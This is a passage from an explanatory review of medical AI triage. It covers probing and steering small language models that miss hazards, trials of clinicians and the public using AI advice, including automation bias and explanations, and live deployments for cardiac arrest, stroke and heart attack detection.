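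The phrase search also exaggerated the gap. The prompt presented each case as shared by a care coordinator, so Qwen often recommended contacting "the patient's healthcare provider", which the search did not count. A refined search raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%. Qwen may therefore have given adequate warnings in about 40 of the 79 cases counted as misses, but it still missed the other 39.

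### Four attempts to correct the misses

The researchers tried three correction methods on Qwen and one on Steerling-8B, a model designed to route its calculations through 33,732 named medical concepts. The table shows how many missed hazards each method corrected and how many correct detections it lost.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Same change with random concepts, features or direction |
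|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering (Steerling, physician-written cases only) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Activation patching, strength 1 (Qwen) | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | Not reported |
| Steering vector, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run at this strength |

Concept steering did no better than random changes, and the result in the table even came from switching the hazard concepts off. Steerling was also a poor model to correct, since it flagged harmless cases (30%) almost as often as hazards (35%). If switching off concepts had only made it answer again, independently of its first answer, it would have flagged physician-written hazards at its usual rate of 36%. It would then have corrected about 36% of the hazards it had missed and lost about 64% of those it had detected. Switching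 off random concepts had a similar effect, correcting 31% and losing 62%.

Changing the autoencoder features had no effect, even though 3,695 of them were statistically associated with hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But the autoencoder was not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active per token. Altering random features also had no effect, so the change may never have reached the model's calculations. The paper does not describe a positive control, which would test whether the same code can change a behaviour known to respond to steering.

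Activation patching usually means copying hidden states from one run of a model into another. In this study, it meant adding the average difference in hidden states between detected and missed hazards. The steering vector was the same kind of difference, calculated one layer later. The two methods are more similar than the table suggests because they were applied at different strengths. At strength 5, patching corrected 16 misses and lost 5 detections, while at strength 1 the steering vector corrected 5 and lost 5.

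The strongest steering vector raised Qwen's detections from 65 to 80 of 144 hazards. The gain was probably not due to random disturbance, because at strength 5 a random direction corrected only 3 misses and lost 9 detections. However, the researchers calculated the vector from the same hazards they tested it on, which favours the method. They also don't report how many harmless cases the steered model flagged. If steering made Qwen recommend urgent care more often for everyone, it would correct misses but also raise more false alarms, as lowering a classifier's threshold does.

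### Whether the model "knows"

Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen encodes near-perfect knowledge of hazards but fails to act on it. One reason to doubt this is that physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. The probe could therefore gain accuracy by telling invented cases from real ones. The paper reports no control for this, such as separate AUCs for the physician-written cases and the real messages.

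Whether a case was physician-written or a real message can't fully explain the probe's AUC of 0.982. Based on the published numbers, a rule that called every physician-written case a hazard and every real message harmless would be right in 320 of 400 cases and have an AUC of 0.83.

An AUC of 0.982 means the probe misranked about 660 of the 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a harmless case. Physicians wrote both cases in 8,976 of these pairs. Even if all the errors fell there, the probe would have ranked about 93% of those pairs correctly, so it did distinguish hazards from harmless cases when physicians wrote both. Both cases were real messages in only 2,256 pairs. If all the errors fell among those instead, the probe would have ranked only about 71% of them correctly, so the study leaves much more doubt about how the probe would do on real messages.

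A second reason for doubt is that the probe worked almost as well at the earliest layer tested, where its AUC was 0.964. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a linear classifier can easily identify words from the earliest layers. Basu and colleagues also averaged the hidden states over the whole input, so at that layer the probe received something close to a list of the input's words. A classifier that only counted words might have done nearly as well, but they did not report one.

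If the woman with the torn aorta writes "tearing", for example, the hidden states will reflect that word whether or not the model treats it as a sign of danger. A probe can learn from the physicians' labels that the word usually means danger, in which case the medical judgement comes from the labels and only the word comes from the model.

A model's internal state may contain the information that a case is dangerous without the model using that information in its answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the hidden states for the parts of the image that contained objects, but those states had no causal influence on the answer. The corresponding states in the middle layers did influence the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them.

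Researchers can test whether a model uses a decodable signal by removing the probe's direction from the hidden state and checking whether the answers change. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits this approach to Elazar and colleagues. Basu and colleagues did not run this test. Their steering vector separated detected from missed hazards and only partly overlapped with the direction that separated hazards from harmless cases (a cosine similarity of 0.50, where 1 means the same direction). The weak steering results are therefore weak evidence about whether Qwen used the signal that the probe found.

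### Detecting errors without correcting them

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) ran a removal test and a positive control, using medical exam questions rather than triage cases. Liu looked for "overthinking" errors, in which Llama-3.1-8B gave a wrong answer to a question it answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts. A probe distinguished these from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, though always guessing "other" would have been right 66.7% of the time.

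Liu then tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The same code changed how often the model refused requests, so the failure was not due to a broken method. Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions had almost no effect on average. The model's correct reasoning therefore seems to depend on something along the same direction as the error signal, which would explain why steering along it did not help. A small network trained to adjust the hidden states raised accuracy, but only by 2.8 points.

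A second probe, trained to predict whether an answer was correct, was more useful. Withholding the 40% of answers it rated least reliable raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. In triage, the withheld cases could go to a nurse. But the probe's AUC on the test questions was only 0.61. A simpler method, running the model ten times on each question and taking the most common answer, reached 72.7% accuracy without withholding any answers, though it took ten times as much computation.

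Basu and colleagues also propose using a probe as an independent safety monitor that flags likely misses for human review. This monitor would be another classifier, so it would need the same outside checks as a sepsis alert. If part of its accuracy came from telling invented cases from real messages, it would be less accurate in a clinic, where every message is real.

### How the answer format takes effect

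The dispute over ChatGPT Health's exam format did not settle where inside a model the format changes the result. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three small open models, using patient-style versions of Mount Sinai's 60 vignettes. The team presented each case in the same words, with and without multiple-choice instructions after it.

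They trained probes to identify the 28 cases for which emergency care was an accepted answer, once using hidden states from the vignette and once using the state at the end of the prompt, from which the model produces the first token of its answer. The probes used autoencoder features of these states rather than their raw values.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, multiple choice | 55.0% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
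| Correct answers, free text | 71.7% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| Urgency AUC in the vignette, multiple choice | 0.954 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Urgency AUC in the vignette, free text | 0.962 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Urgency AUC at the answer position, multiple choice | 0.871 | 0.836 | 0.525 |
| Urgency AUC at the answer position, free text | 0.879 | 0.796 | 0.485 |

The multiple-choice format made the smallest model perform worse and the 12B model perform better. The difference for Qwen could be due to chance. The team concludes that the format probably affects how the model selects its answer, not how it processes the case.

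The vignette results give this conclusion less support than they seem to. The answer options come after the vignette, and a hidden state can't reflect later tokens, so the two formats had to give nearly identical results on the vignette. The team acknowledges that this guarantees some of the similarity. A stronger test would put the instructions first and compare the vignette's hidden states again. The team put the instructions first in a separate experiment, but only to predict which answers would change between formats.

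The AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00 may also be too high. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note in their paper on the format dispute that the paired Mount Sinai vignettes, with and without objective data, have the same correct answer. The probe's training set excluded only the case being tested, so it still included the other version of that case. The probe could score well by matching the patient's story to that version and using its label. Leaving out both versions would remove this advantage.

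Urgency became harder to decode at the answer position in both formats, so this drop alone can't explain why answers differed between formats. For Qwen, the probe did no better than chance there, yet the model still chose an accepted answer in 75% of multiple-choice cases, so Qwen must have had some information about urgency that the probe did not detect. The team examined only one of Qwen's layers, and the autoencoder they used reproduced the hidden states with an error of about 34%. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent.

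The team estimated each feature's direct effect on the scores for A, B, C and D to see what influenced the choice of letter. In the two Gemma models, features most active on the multiple-choice instructions accounted for 93% and 92% of the total effect. The three features in each model that the team had identified as medical contributed nothing.

These percentages include features that raise all four letters equally, which makes the model answer with a letter but doesn't affect which letter it chooses. The difference between the chosen letter and the runner-up is more relevant to triage, and features most active on the vignette supplied 23% of it in the 12B model. The instruction features may also contain information about the patient, since their tokens come after the vignette. When the team removed or counteracted features associated with the format in the 4B model, at most 2 of 60 answers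 changed, so they have not shown that these features cause the effect.

Assigning the four pieces of advice to different letters raised the 4B model's multiple-choice accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its free-text score. With the original lettering, the model had often chosen option B, "see a doctor in the next few weeks", when the accepted answer was 24 to 48 hours. After the change, it tended to choose the same advice under its new letter rather than stay with B, but it switched to a better answer often enough to improve its score. The original pairing of letters and advice therefore seems to explain most of this model's accuracy loss in the multiple-choice format. Rearranging the options did not remove the gap between formats in the other two models.

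### What small models leave unknown

The models in these studies have between 4 billion and 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Outside researchers can't run the same tests on ChatGPT Health or other commercial chatbots without access to their hidden states. So they don't know whether those systems have a similar gap between internal signals and advice, or whether steering would work better on them.

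The small models' results are a poor basis for guessing how commercial models behave. The format effect reversed between two sizes of Gemma, so it may not follow a simple trend as models grow. The smallest model also had a more basic problem, choosing emergency care in only 2 of 1,380 prompts with rearranged options. Many commercial models write long reasoning before they answer, which gives them more steps in which to use information about urgency or lose it.

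Evidence on larger models comes from their written output. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1% to 9.1% of items in a test on cancer cases, the models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but did not follow it in their final decision. This gap is much smaller than the one Basu and colleagues report, but it counts only knowledge that appears in the written reasoning. A model may also mention a step without judging it correct.

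The findings apply more directly to hospitals that run small open models on their own computers, as Zhang and colleagues propose for emergency departments. Such a hospital could train a probe on its own patients' messages and check whether the probe detects hazards that the model's answers miss.

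## Experiments with clinicians and patients

In the tests described so far, researchers scored the AI's output, and nobody had to act on it. In practice, a patient may misread or ignore good advice, and a doctor may follow bad advice that she would have rejected when less busy. Experiments can measure these effects by randomly assigning people to make decisions with or without AI, or by giving some of them advice that the researchers know is wrong.

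### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran the British trial that Lin describes and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in written scenarios, such as that of a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-level scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Participants chose a level and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers checked the conditions against a list from four other doctors.

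Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
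| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of urgency | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

In every group that used a chatbot, fewer than 34.5% of participants named a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. Control participants were also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

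The result for urgency, which matters more in an emergency, was less stark. The chatbots made people neither better nor worse at deciding where to go for help. All four groups did about equally well, choosing the right level of urgency in 43% of cases overall, and all tended to choose one that was too low. The models alone were only moderately good at this task, so less accuracy could be lost when people used them.

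### Where the conversation lost information

The table shows that accuracy first dropped when participants described the scenario to the chatbot. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time when given what participants typed. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the participant supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those.

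At least as much information was lost between the chatbots' replies and the participants' final answers. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The chatbot caused some of the failures. When two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In two conversations, it first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. One participant held back some information and used it to test the chatbot's suggestions, which is a sensible way for someone without medical training to check advice.

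Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with an LLM playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. Their choices of urgency level were also oddly uniform, either always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to real people's success. Simulated users like those SIM-UT offers may be more lifelike, but developers would need to check them against real conversations before relying on them.

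The participants were not ill or frightened, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each. Someone in real pain might describe it more carefully or less carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. But these models could already identify the relevant condition about 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge alone probably wouldn't have helped much.

### Accepting wrong advice and refusing correct advice

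Clinicians should be better judges of advice than the public, but they can still trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other information contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into commission, when a clinician follows wrong advice, and omission, when she fails to act because the machine did not prompt her. A nurse who relaxes because no sepsis alert has appeared makes an error of omission. The opposite tendency, dismissing correct advice because it comes from a machine, is often called algorithm aversion.

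Suppose a clinician has to decide whether each of 100 patients is urgent. Alone, she is right about 75 of them, and the AI is right about 85. Both are right about 65 patients, only the AI is right about 20, only the clinician is right about 10, and both are wrong about 5. When they agree, she keeps her answer, so the result depends on the 30 disagreements:

correct decisions = 65 + 20a + 10(1 − c)

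Here a is the share of correct advice she accepts when she had thought otherwise, and c is the share of wrong advice she accepts.

| How she handles disagreements | a | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0% | 0% | 75 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 85 |
| Follows the AI half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 80 |
| Usually tells good advice from bad | 80% | 30% | 88 |
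| Refuses most correct advice, accepts most wrong advice | 30% | 80% | 73 |

If the clinician follows the AI at random, the team ends up between 75 and 85. It falls below both only if she accepts wrong advice more than twice as often as correct advice. This could happen if the wrong advice is familiar and the correct advice is surprising. For example, she might give up her suspicion of a torn aorta because the AI suggests a strained muscle, a far more common cause of back pain. With another patient, who looks well, she might dismiss the AI's warning of a torn aorta as far-fetched.

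A trial of 50 physicians suggests that doctors don't use much of the correct help an LLM can offer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine and gave half of them access to an LLM alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median diagnostic scores as 76% with the LLM and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have rejected good suggestions, or they may never have received them, because they chose what to type, as the patients in the British trial did.

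### Clinicians given deliberately wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested good and bad AI advice on the same group of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, which included laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

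The clinicians first judged two vignettes without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. They then judged six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased model. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see image explanations with the predictions, because regulatory guidance had recommended explanations as a safeguard against model errors.

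| Change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The harm from bad advice was about four times the benefit from good advice. If these averages held in practice, a model without explanations would help overall only if its predictions were biased in fewer than about 20% of cases (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)). The experiment used a biased prediction in half the cases, which is more than a hospital should tolerate, but a bias that affects one group of patients could easily reach that rate within the group.

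A smaller trial found a similar problem with chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the vignettes for half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7).

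Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger, about 28 points if the other three cases were unaffected. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the doctors who read the wrong advice may have done even worse.

However, this trial had no group working without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. Jabbour's experiment included an unaided baseline, so it is better evidence that wrong advice makes clinicians perform worse than they would alone.

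Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An emergency department at night may have mostly junior doctors, so the result for inexperienced radiologists could often be the more relevant one. But the size of the drop partly reflects the ten correct suggestions at the start, which were meant to build trust.

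Similar errors have affected patients' treatment. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 review, cites a study of automated ECG readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm and prevent blood clots.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians using the biased model were 2.3 points more accurate when they saw explanations. The interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so explanations could have slightly worsened the loss of accuracy caused by the model, had no effect on it, or removed more than half of it, but they clearly did not remove all of it.

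This result is discouraging because the explanations showed signs of the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they visibly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Unfaithful explanations therefore don't account for the failure. The clinicians may not have recognised the highlighting as a sign of the fault, because a heat map doesn't show how the model used the area it highlights.

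Explanations added little to good advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added to the prediction. The 0.8-point gain from the heat map could be due to chance. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may explain part of even the first gain.

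*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that an LLM's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. The benefit was much smaller when the lists were biased, and adding the model's chain of thought or further analysis did not restore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, concludes more generally that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

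This is less surprising if an explanation works as an argument for the model's answer. A model that wrongly suggests pneumonia will usually give reasons for pneumonia, and a busy doctor may read only those. According to the same review, people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check, so explanations might help if they made checking quicker, for example by linking each claim to the line of the record it came from. The experiments above don't test that, because a doctor can't easily verify a heat map.

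### Benefits in emergency decisions

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) found a large benefit from correct alerts in an experiment with emergency physicians in Türkiye. The 231 physicians, about half of them general practitioners working in emergency departments, viewed 20 chest X-rays, ten of which showed a collapsed lung. They first judged each X-ray alone, then saw the same image with the output of a commercial classifier and decided whether to order a CT scan. In positive cases, the classifier drew a box around the abnormality and gave a confidence score.

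In the five subtle cases, 54.8% of responses identified the collapsed lung without AI. With the AI alert, 85.0% had either already identified it or ordered a CT. Of the 339 responses that had initially ruled out a collapsed lung, 211 (62%) changed to ordering a CT, and the other 128 did not, even though the AI was right.

Some of those 128 may have accepted the alert. The second question was only about ordering a CT, and a doctor who now saw the collapsed lung clearly on the X-ray might have considered a scan unnecessary. Therefore, 38% is an upper limit on how often these doctors dismissed the finding. The study also reports that the intention to order a CT rose from 8.1% to 26.7% across all the X-rays, but this is partly an artefact of the coding, because a doctor who answered "yes, collapsed lung" to the first question counted as not wanting a CT, whatever they would have done next. The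 answers to the two questions conflicted in 30% of responses.

The larger limitation is that the researchers included no X-ray that the classifier got wrong, so a doctor who obeyed every alert without looking at the X-rays would have scored perfectly. The experiment shows that alerts can help doctors correct missed diagnoses, but not whether the same doctors would have noticed a false alert.

The same limitation affects an experiment on chest pain triage. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a clinic patient who had felt tired and breathless after a walk. Guidelines called for full-dose aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Only 12% of the physicians chose this at first, while 62% ordered a stress test within two or three days and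 26% asked the patient to come back in a week.

The physicians answered four questions about the patient's triage, risk and treatment, and could revise each answer after advice from GPT-4. Their average score rose from 47% to 65% when the actor was a white man and from 63% to 80% when the actor was a Black woman. Much of the gain came from the triage question. GPT-4 received a written summary that mentioned a subtle change on the ECG, whereas the physicians had to spot it in the tracing. The researchers doubt that this difference explains the benefit, because the patient's HEART score would have been moderate with or without the ECG point.

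The experiment had no group that reconsidered without AI, and it included only one patient. When the researchers asked ChatGPT again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the physicians would have resisted that answer, especially since most of them had already given it.

### Flags in place of instructions

The wording of AI advice might protect people even if explanations don't reliably do so. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested this in a task close to emergency dispatch. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, with instructions to choose the police only if they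 thought the man might turn violent. The summaries randomly varied the man's race and whether he was Muslim.

Without AI, neither group showed a detectable bias. The researchers then trained a language model to recommend calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When clinicians saw its output as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for a Black man as for a white man. When they saw the same model's output only as a flag for risk of violence, the ratio was 1.12, a difference that could be due to chance.

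The intervals for those two ratios overlap substantially, so they alone don't prove that the wording matters. On a second, more convincing measure, a biased instruction to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians would do so by 2.82 (interval 1.81 to 4.40), while a biased flag multiplied them by 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33).

Flags may also weaken good advice. With the unbiased model, an instruction multiplied the odds by 2.74 and a flag by only 1.57, though these intervals overlap too. In the earlier formula, softer wording lowers c but probably also lowers a. Softer wording is worth using where the AI's errors are serious and the clinician's own judgement is good, but it could do harm if the AI is right in most disagreements, as in the example with 100 patients.

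### Showing uncertainty

A display of uncertainty is meant to lower c without lowering a, by showing people which advice to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 72 AI-trained physicians. They worked through six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors for three of the vignettes. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three LLMs of different families, so it did not depend on ChatGPT's self-assessment.

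Doctors with the display scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The apparent benefit was larger than that of the explanations in Jabbour's experiment, though the tasks and measures differ. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped.

The inserted errors may have made the display look better than it would be in use. Other LLMs may easily detect an error that a researcher has written into ChatGPT's answer. But several models can make the same error on their own, as when several of the six that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested missed the same asthma emergency. Three such models could easily agree on the wrong advice, which would turn the light green and falsely reassure the doctor.

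A display based on the chatbot's own confidence would probably be worse, because the models in the psychiatric vignette test were confident when they were wrong.

### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

A hospital could also require clinicians to record their own answer before they see the AI's. Doctors recorded their answers first in both the Turkish and the chest pain experiments, and many still changed them after seeing the AI's advice. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice from the start, so they don't show whether answering first protects clinicians from wrong advice.

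Recording the first answer also reveals when the clinician and the AI disagree. In the example with 100 patients, they disagree about 30. If a second clinician settled those and was right 75% of the time, the team would make 65 + 22.5 = 87.5 correct decisions, slightly more than the AI alone. The second clinician would probably be right less often, since cases that cause disagreement tend to be hard. At 60%, the team would make 83 correct decisions, fewer than the AI alone.

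The extra reviews also take time, since nearly a third of patients would need a second opinion. A hospital could limit them to disagreements in which either the clinician or the AI assigns the patient to level 1 or 2. The reviews would still miss the five patients about whom both are wrong.

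## Live use in dispatch centres and hospitals

Few medical AI models get beyond tests on stored records, and even fewer have shown a meaningful benefit in a randomised trial, according to the commentary *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*. Live studies can measure how many minutes an alert saves and whether patients do better, which the experiments with clinicians could not. But to credit the AI with a change, researchers need to know what would have happened without it, and some study designs show this much better than others.

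### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When a person's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it over the phone, send an ambulance and talk the caller through chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a classifier that analysed live emergency calls in Copenhagen and updated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability crossed a threshold, software randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The main analysis covered 654 calls about confirmed arrests.

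| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Time from the alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Dispatcher started instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The alerts made no clear difference, although the classifier detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and dispatchers missed 22 arrests with an alert on the screen.

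The trial also left little room for improvement, because it included only arrests that the classifier flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without alerts. The researchers had sized the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but the largest possible was 9.5. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to +7 points, so the alerts may have prevented most of the misses or none of them. Random assignment makes the trial good evidence about cause and effect, but it rules out only benefits larger than about 7 points.

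Dispatchers had reason to be sceptical. Only 17.8% of the classifier's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* also points out that the tool didn't explain its predictions. The researchers estimated that following every alert would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That may be acceptable for a condition that kills within minutes. But they excluded false alerts from the main comparison, so the trial doesn't show how often a false alert changed a dispatcher's decision, or whether another patient waited longer as a result.

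### Stroke scans in Houston

When a stroke is caused by a clot in a large artery of the brain, doctors can remove the clot with a thin tube (thrombectomy). *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied software that searches CT scans for such clots and sends an alert to the stroke team's phones within minutes. The team can also view the scan and message each other in the same app.

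Four Houston hospitals started using the alerts one after another, because the researchers thought it impractical to switch alerts on for some patients and off for others. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last because it needed more time to prepare. Hospitals are always trying to speed up stroke care, partly because their certification depends on it, so with a simple before-and-after comparison the researchers could have mistaken improvements already under way for effects of the software. The staggered start let them see what was happening without the software at the hospitals still waiting for it.

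Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (interval 4.2 to 18.2), from a median of about 100. Adjusting for the date barely changed the estimate but widened the interval (0.5 to 22.1 minutes). The design supports a causal claim about the package as a whole, though not a very secure one, because the study had only four hospitals. The researchers suggest that some of the gain may come from easier messaging and from staff knowing that colleagues could see how fast they worked.

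The researchers checked for harms and found similar rates of bleeding in the brain before and after (17% and 18%). Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, which seems too large an effect for a difference of 11 minutes. That comparison did not adjust for hospital or date, and fewer of the later patients had clots in the internal carotid artery, which predict a higher risk of death. Disability at 90 days did not clearly improve. The study also included only patients who had the procedure, so it could not count anyone who missed treatment because both the software and the doctors overlooked the clot.

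*The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reports faster treatment with this software, but it compares 84 patients from before the software's introduction with 138 from afterwards at a single hospital. The data cover four years, so other changes during that time may have contributed to the improvement. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software.

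### ECG alerts for heart attacks

The ARISE trial randomly assigned 43,994 patients to have their ECGs read with or without AI. The American College of Cardiology's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Rapid Identification of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction With Electrocardiogram* (2023) reports that patients in the AI group reached the room where doctors open blocked arteries 43.3 minutes after their ECG, compared with 52.3 minutes in the other group. Heart function and length of stay were about the same in the two groups.

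The review *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial's analysis included only 77 patients in the AI group and 68 in the control group. It also notes that the trial took place at a single centre and that the analysis did not keep all patients in their randomly assigned groups, which may have favoured the AI. The nine-minute gain is plausible, but it deserves less confidence than a result from a randomised trial of 44,000 people normally would.

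The review suggests that more consistent treatment times contributed to its odds ratio of 0.73 for cardiac death, but the numbers don't fit that explanation. That odds ratio can't reach the reported significance (p = 0.029) in 145 patients, so it presumably covers everyone in the trial. It would then imply about 30 fewer cardiac deaths in the AI group, and treating 77 people nine minutes sooner can't have prevented that many. The alerts may have helped patients with other heart problems, or the result may be partly chance. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) gives some support to the first possibility. This randomised trial of 15,965 hospital patients tested ECG alerts that warned of a high risk of death from any cause, and it met its primary outcome.

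Average treatment times also leave out missed heart attacks, because a patient who is never sent for treatment has no treatment time. MDedge reports a sensitivity of 88.8% for the ARISE system and quotes Nallamothu, a cardiologist not involved in the trial, as saying that missing one heart attack in ten "can still be considered a big deal".

*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,524 patients in Busan, South Korea. Doctors saw the AI's reading on alternate days. The average time from arrival to opening the artery was 40.0 minutes on AI days and 47.3 minutes on other days. The difference was largest for patients with atypical symptoms such as stomach pain or dizziness, who waited 42.3 minutes on AI days and 57.1 minutes on other days.

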